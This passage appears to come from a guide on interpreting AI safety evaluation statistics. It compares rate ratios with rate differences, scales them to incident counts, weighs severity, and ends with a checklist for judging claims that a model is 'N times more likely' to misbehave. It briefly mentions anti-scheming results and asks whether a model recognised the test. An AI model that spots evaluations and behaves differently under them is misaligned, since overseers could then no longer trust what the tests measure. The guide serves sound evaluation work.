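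Evaluators who convert a difference in rates into a count of events should convert its interval too. The interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.85 percentage points, so the 40,000 extra events expected from model B in 10 million responses could be as few as 1,000 or as many as 85,000.

Scaling also explains why we can't rank models by raw incident counts. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, a system with more users has more opportunities to fail. A model that misbehaves once per million responses will produce 6,000 incidents in 6 billion responses. A model with three times that rate will produce 3,000 incidents in 1 billion responses, so the safer model will have twice as many incidents.

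### Which measure suits which decision

The ratio is more useful for finding causes. If a behaviour triples after a change in training, developers have reason to investigate the change even if the behaviour is still very rare. Ratios are also suited to predicting rates in a setting with a different baseline, although the anti-scheming results show why such predictions need checking.

Decisions about releasing a model, paying for a safeguard or hiring people to review incidents depend on the number of events, so the difference in rates is the right measure for them. Switching from A to B adds one event for every 250 responses. If a safeguard would bring B's rate down to A's, preventing one event costs as much as running the safeguard on 250 responses. When a single event would be intolerable, the upper limit on each model's own rate matters more than the ratio or the difference.

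Severity needs separate consideration because neither the ratio nor the difference accounts for it. Suppose one model produces 4 more rude responses per 1,000 than another, but the other gives dangerous instructions in 2 more responses per million. The first difference is 2,000 times as large, so the dangerous instructions matter more if one such response does more than 2,000 times the harm of a rude one. Severity can also vary within a category, so a model with three times as many events as another may have mostly mild ones. Evaluators often leave severity out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

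### Questions to ask about "N times more likely"

A reader who finds a ratio with no supporting figures can ask these questions in order:

1. **What are the two rates?** If the source doesn't give them, the baseline rate is at most 1 divided by N, but it could be far lower.
2. **How many events did each model produce?** If either count is below about 10, treat N as a rough guide to size. If the baseline count is zero, ask for a lower limit instead.
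3. **What counts as an event, and out of what?** Check whether the rates are per response, prompt or task, and whether both models had the same number of tries.
4. **Who chose the comparison, and when?** A ratio picked from many behaviours or baseline models after the test is probably too high.
5. **Does the interval allow for repeated or shared prompts?** If not, ask how many different prompts produced the events.
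6. **How often does the grader wrongly flag a response?** If its false-positive rate is close to the baseline rate or differs between the models, ask whether people re-checked the flags.
7. **Do the test conditions resemble the intended use?** Look for a result from realistic prompts, and for signs that either model recognised the test.
8. **How many extra events would there be in that use, and how bad is each one?** Multiply the difference, with both ends of its interval, by the expected number of responses before considering severity.
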